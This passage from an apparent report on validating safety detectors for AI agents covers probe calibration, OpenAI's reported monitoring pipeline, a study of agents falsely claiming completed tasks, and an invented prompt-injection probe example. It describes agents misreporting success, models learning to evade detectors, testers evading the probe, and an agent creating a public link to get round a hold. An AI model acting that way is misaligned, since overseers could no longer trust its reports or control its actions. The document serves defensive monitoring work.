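7. Run the final test once, with some attacks by people who know how the detector works. This catches detectors with a high AUROC and almost no recall at the chosen threshold.
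8. Run a log-only trial, and review the alarms and a sample of unflagged cases. This catches differences between the test data and live traffic.
9. Try the action on a small random group of users. This catches harm from the intervention, and agents that find a way round it.
10. Repeat the calibration and final test after any change to the model, the detector, the tools or the users. This catches probes that no longer read a fine-tuned model correctly.

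Developers can repeat steps 2 to 5 as often as they like while they improve the detector. After step 6, they can't change anything without starting again from step 6. If the detector fails the final test and they adjust it, they need a new test set.

Step 5 resembles external validation in medicine, where researchers test a diagnostic model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. In step 10, changes to the model include further training. If that training uses a detector's score, the detector's earlier validation no longer counts, because the model may learn to avoid triggering the detector instead of avoiding the behaviour.

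### Matching the evidence to the action

The evidence an operator needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let b be the benefit of acting on a correct alarm and c the cost of acting on a false one. If a share p of alarms is correct, acting on all of them is worthwhile on average when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Rearranging gives the minimum precision:

p > c / (b + c)

A single precision requirement can't suit every action. If wrongly stopping a run wastes one hour and correctly stopping one saves 19 hours, precision has to exceed 5% for the detector to save time overall. If a correct stop saves only one hour, precision has to exceed 50%.

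| Use of the score | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Logging | A definition of the behaviour and the alarm unit |
| Ranking cases for review | Checked labels, a grouped split, and more unsafe cases found than by random review or a simple baseline |
| Blocking a single action | All ten steps, with an acceptable false-positive rate per task on the operator's own traffic |
| Stopping a run | The same, plus enough precision to justify the lost work and alarms that come before the harm |
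| Removing another safeguard | High recall for every expected kind of attack, and tests with unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers |

The last row, unlike the others, concerns what happens when the detector flags nothing. A detector with few false alarms may block actions even if it misses many attacks, as long as the other safeguards remain. But an operator who stops asking users for approval relies on the detector to catch what those users would have caught.

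OpenAI uses its probes only for the first screening. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes are supposed to catch as many risks as they can and may raise false alarms. A language model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines anything the reviewer finds suspicious. Frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so they are reviewed even if the probes would have missed a risk in them.

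On other traffic, according to Diario TI, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the probes let through, because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. If the probes miss 20 unsafe cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%; if they miss three, it is 14%. Such sampling can therefore reveal a repeated failure but will probably miss a rare one.

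### A detector suited to review

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a detector of false success, which occurs when an agent tells a customer it has completed a task but hasn't. For example, an airline agent might say it has processed a refund when the database contains no refund.

Advani used 9,876 recorded customer-service runs from eight model families. The benchmark identifies failed runs by checking the final state of the database. To separate false successes from honest failures, Advani searched the agent's last message for phrases that claim completion or admit a problem. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

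A classifier that counts words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. The labels depend on phrases in the last message, which the classifier could have learned, but removing the 30 most important trigger words lowered its AUROC by only 0.001 on a random split. On a second benchmark, where the labels come from a database field and the detector reads only the agent's calls to other software, the AUROC was 0.95.

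Language-model judges did worse, with an AUROC of at most 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full task specification. They tended to rate runs as successful when the agent sounded confident. When flagging the same share of runs, Advani's detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

An AUROC of 0.83 is enough for ranking cases but not for automatic correction. The 8,762 runs include 616 false successes (7%) and 8,146 real ones. If staff review the highest-scoring 10%, they read 876 runs, and about 30% of these would be real successes even with a perfect detector, because there are only 616 false successes to find. If the detector places 72% of the false successes in this group, staff would find about 443 of them, and about half of the alarms would be false. A random review of the same size would find about 62.

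That makes the alarms useful to staff who only have to check whether a refund exists. If the system repeated every flagged task automatically, about half of the repeats would duplicate a refund or booking that had already gone through. Advani likewise recommends using the detectors to decide which cases people look at first. The calculation leaves out the honest failures and unclear cases, which would appear in real traffic and might raise alarms too.

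### An invented detector from start to finish

The probe in the contract above can now go through the whole sequence. All the figures are invented. The operator expects one task in 1,000 to be hijacked, or 20 a week, and is considering three decisions:

- Hold an outgoing e-mail or file until the user approves it. At most 0.5% of safe tasks may raise a false alarm, and at least 10% of alarms must be correct.
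- Stop the whole run. At least 50% of alarms must be correct.
- Abolish the approval prompts that users already see for some outgoing e-mails. For every kind of attack, the lower end of the 95% interval for recall must be at least 80%.

A false hold wastes three minutes, and the operator estimates that a correct hold saves ten hours. By the formula above, a precision of 0.5% would be enough. The operator requires 10% because users who see almost nothing but false alarms stop reading them. Once the data are on hold, stopping the run wastes another 30 minutes if the alarm is false and saves about 30 more if it is correct, which gives the limit of 50%.

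The first version of the probe has an AUROC of 0.98. The label check then shows that in 180 of 1,000 runs labelled "hijacked", the agent ignored the attacker and no data left the company. Relabelling these runs as safe lowers the AUROC to 0.94, and splitting by task lowers it further to 0.90.

A baseline that uses only run length and tool counts scores 0.74, and the text classifier scores 0.89. The probe's lead over the text classifier is too small to matter, but the team keeps the probe because it takes less compute. At a provisional threshold, the probe flags 31% of the runs in which the agent ignored an attack. The team adds more of these runs to the training data, which reduces this to 7%.

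Next, the team leaves one kind of attack out of training at a time and tests the probe on it. The average AUROC is 0.85, but it is only 0.66 for instructions hidden in calendar invitations. A probe trained on calendar attacks reaches 0.92, so the activations contain a usable signal. The team adds calendar examples to the training data, so calendar attacks can no longer serve as an unfamiliar attack. For the final test, it has reserved instructions hidden in spreadsheet comments, which it had never used in the project.

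The team now freezes the probe. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of safe tasks score above the threshold, the team needs at least 598 independent safe tasks. The operator has 2,000, so up to four of them are allowed to score above the threshold. About two of the 2,000 tasks are probably hijacked, and their high scores could push the threshold up. Reviewers therefore read the 20 highest-scoring tasks and remove any hijacked ones before the team sets the threshold.

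In the final test, the probe raises false alarms on six of 3,000 new safe tasks (0.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.44%). The test also contains 200 staged hijacks.

| Where the attacker hid the instruction | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 98% |
| Web pages | 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| Calendar invitations | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
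| Spreadsheet comments (unfamiliar) | 24 of 50 | 48% | 34% to 63% |

Overall recall is 78%. At the expected prevalence, the operator would see about 16 correct alarms and 40 false ones a week, a precision of 28%. Testers who can see the probe's scores spend 40 hours trying to evade it and find a wording that gets 17 of 20 attacks through.

The four-week log-only trial covers 80,000 tasks and produces 260 alarms, of which 52 are correct. Precision is therefore 20%, and the false-positive rate is 0.26%. Reviewers find no hijacks in 1,000 random unflagged tasks, but they find nine among the 500 unflagged tasks with the highest scores. With these nine misses, recall is at most 85%. The random sample is compatible with up to 239 misses, so recall could be as low as 18%.

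The operator then turns on holds for a random tenth of users for four weeks. The probe holds 26 tasks, five of them hijacked, and the overall share of tasks completed doesn't measurably change. In one of the hijacked tasks, the agent responds to the hold by creating a public link to the folder. The operator adds public links to the list of outgoing actions and then has to repeat the calibration, final test and log-only trial with links included.

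If the results hold up, the probe can be allowed to block outgoing data until a user approves it. It should not be allowed to stop runs, because only 20% of its alarms are correct. The existing approval prompts must also stay, because the probe missed half of the unfamiliar attacks and informed testers could evade it.

### Objections

The requirements depend on the action, so a detector can still be useful even though none of Gao's reached the highest level. A detector that doesn't qualify to block actions may still rank cases for review, and one that protects against a disaster may be worth acting on even if nearly all its alarms are false. For example, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after a serious security alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber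 risks* (2026). An unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, but an escaped agent could break into other companies.

A related objection is that a written safety case would prove little. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under commercial pressure, and companies could win approval without changing what they do. This is a strong objection to claims about a whole model, but a claim about a detector's false-positive rate is narrower, and an outsider can check it. A developer could still choose lenient limits or change them after seeing the results.

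Fixing the test plan in advance makes later changes visible. Before testing AlignmentCheck, Abbasi and colleagues registered a hash of their plan, a short code that would no longer match if they altered the text. They predicted that precision at 2% prevalence would be clearly below 50% on both benchmarks. With Claude on AgentDojo, the interval for precision reached 59%, so they reported that the prediction had failed.

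A weak detector is better than none when its alarms only add to existing protection. In the invented log-only trial, reviewers found 52 hijacks by reading 260 flagged tasks, whereas 260 random tasks would probably have contained none. But a weak detector can make things worse if people relax other safeguards because it is there. Suppose the existing approval prompts stop 60% of attacks hidden in spreadsheet comments. If the operator replaces them with the probe, which catches 48%, more attacks will succeed.

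Testing a detector takes time, but skipping the tests can waste more time through false alarms. Reviewing 1,760 tasks in the log-only trial would take about 147 hours at five minutes each. If the operator skipped calibration and the probe raised false alarms on 5% of safe tasks, users would lose about 50 hours a week, compared with 2.6 hours at the measured rate. The time saved would exceed the review time in a little over three weeks. Some tests take almost no extra work, such as splitting existing data by task. Running a monitor can also take more resources than validating it. OpenAI estimates that its system adds 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security.

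No test can cover models that don't exist yet, which is a reason to limit how long a validation lasts. An operator can keep the test cases and calibration procedure ready, run them on each new model before release, and use the detector only for logging and review until it passes. OpenAI similarly evaluates how well monitors can detect a model's unsafe behaviour, both during training and again before deployment. Retesting won't reveal a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the operator also has to keep sampling unflagged cases and limit what the agent can do when the detector misses something.
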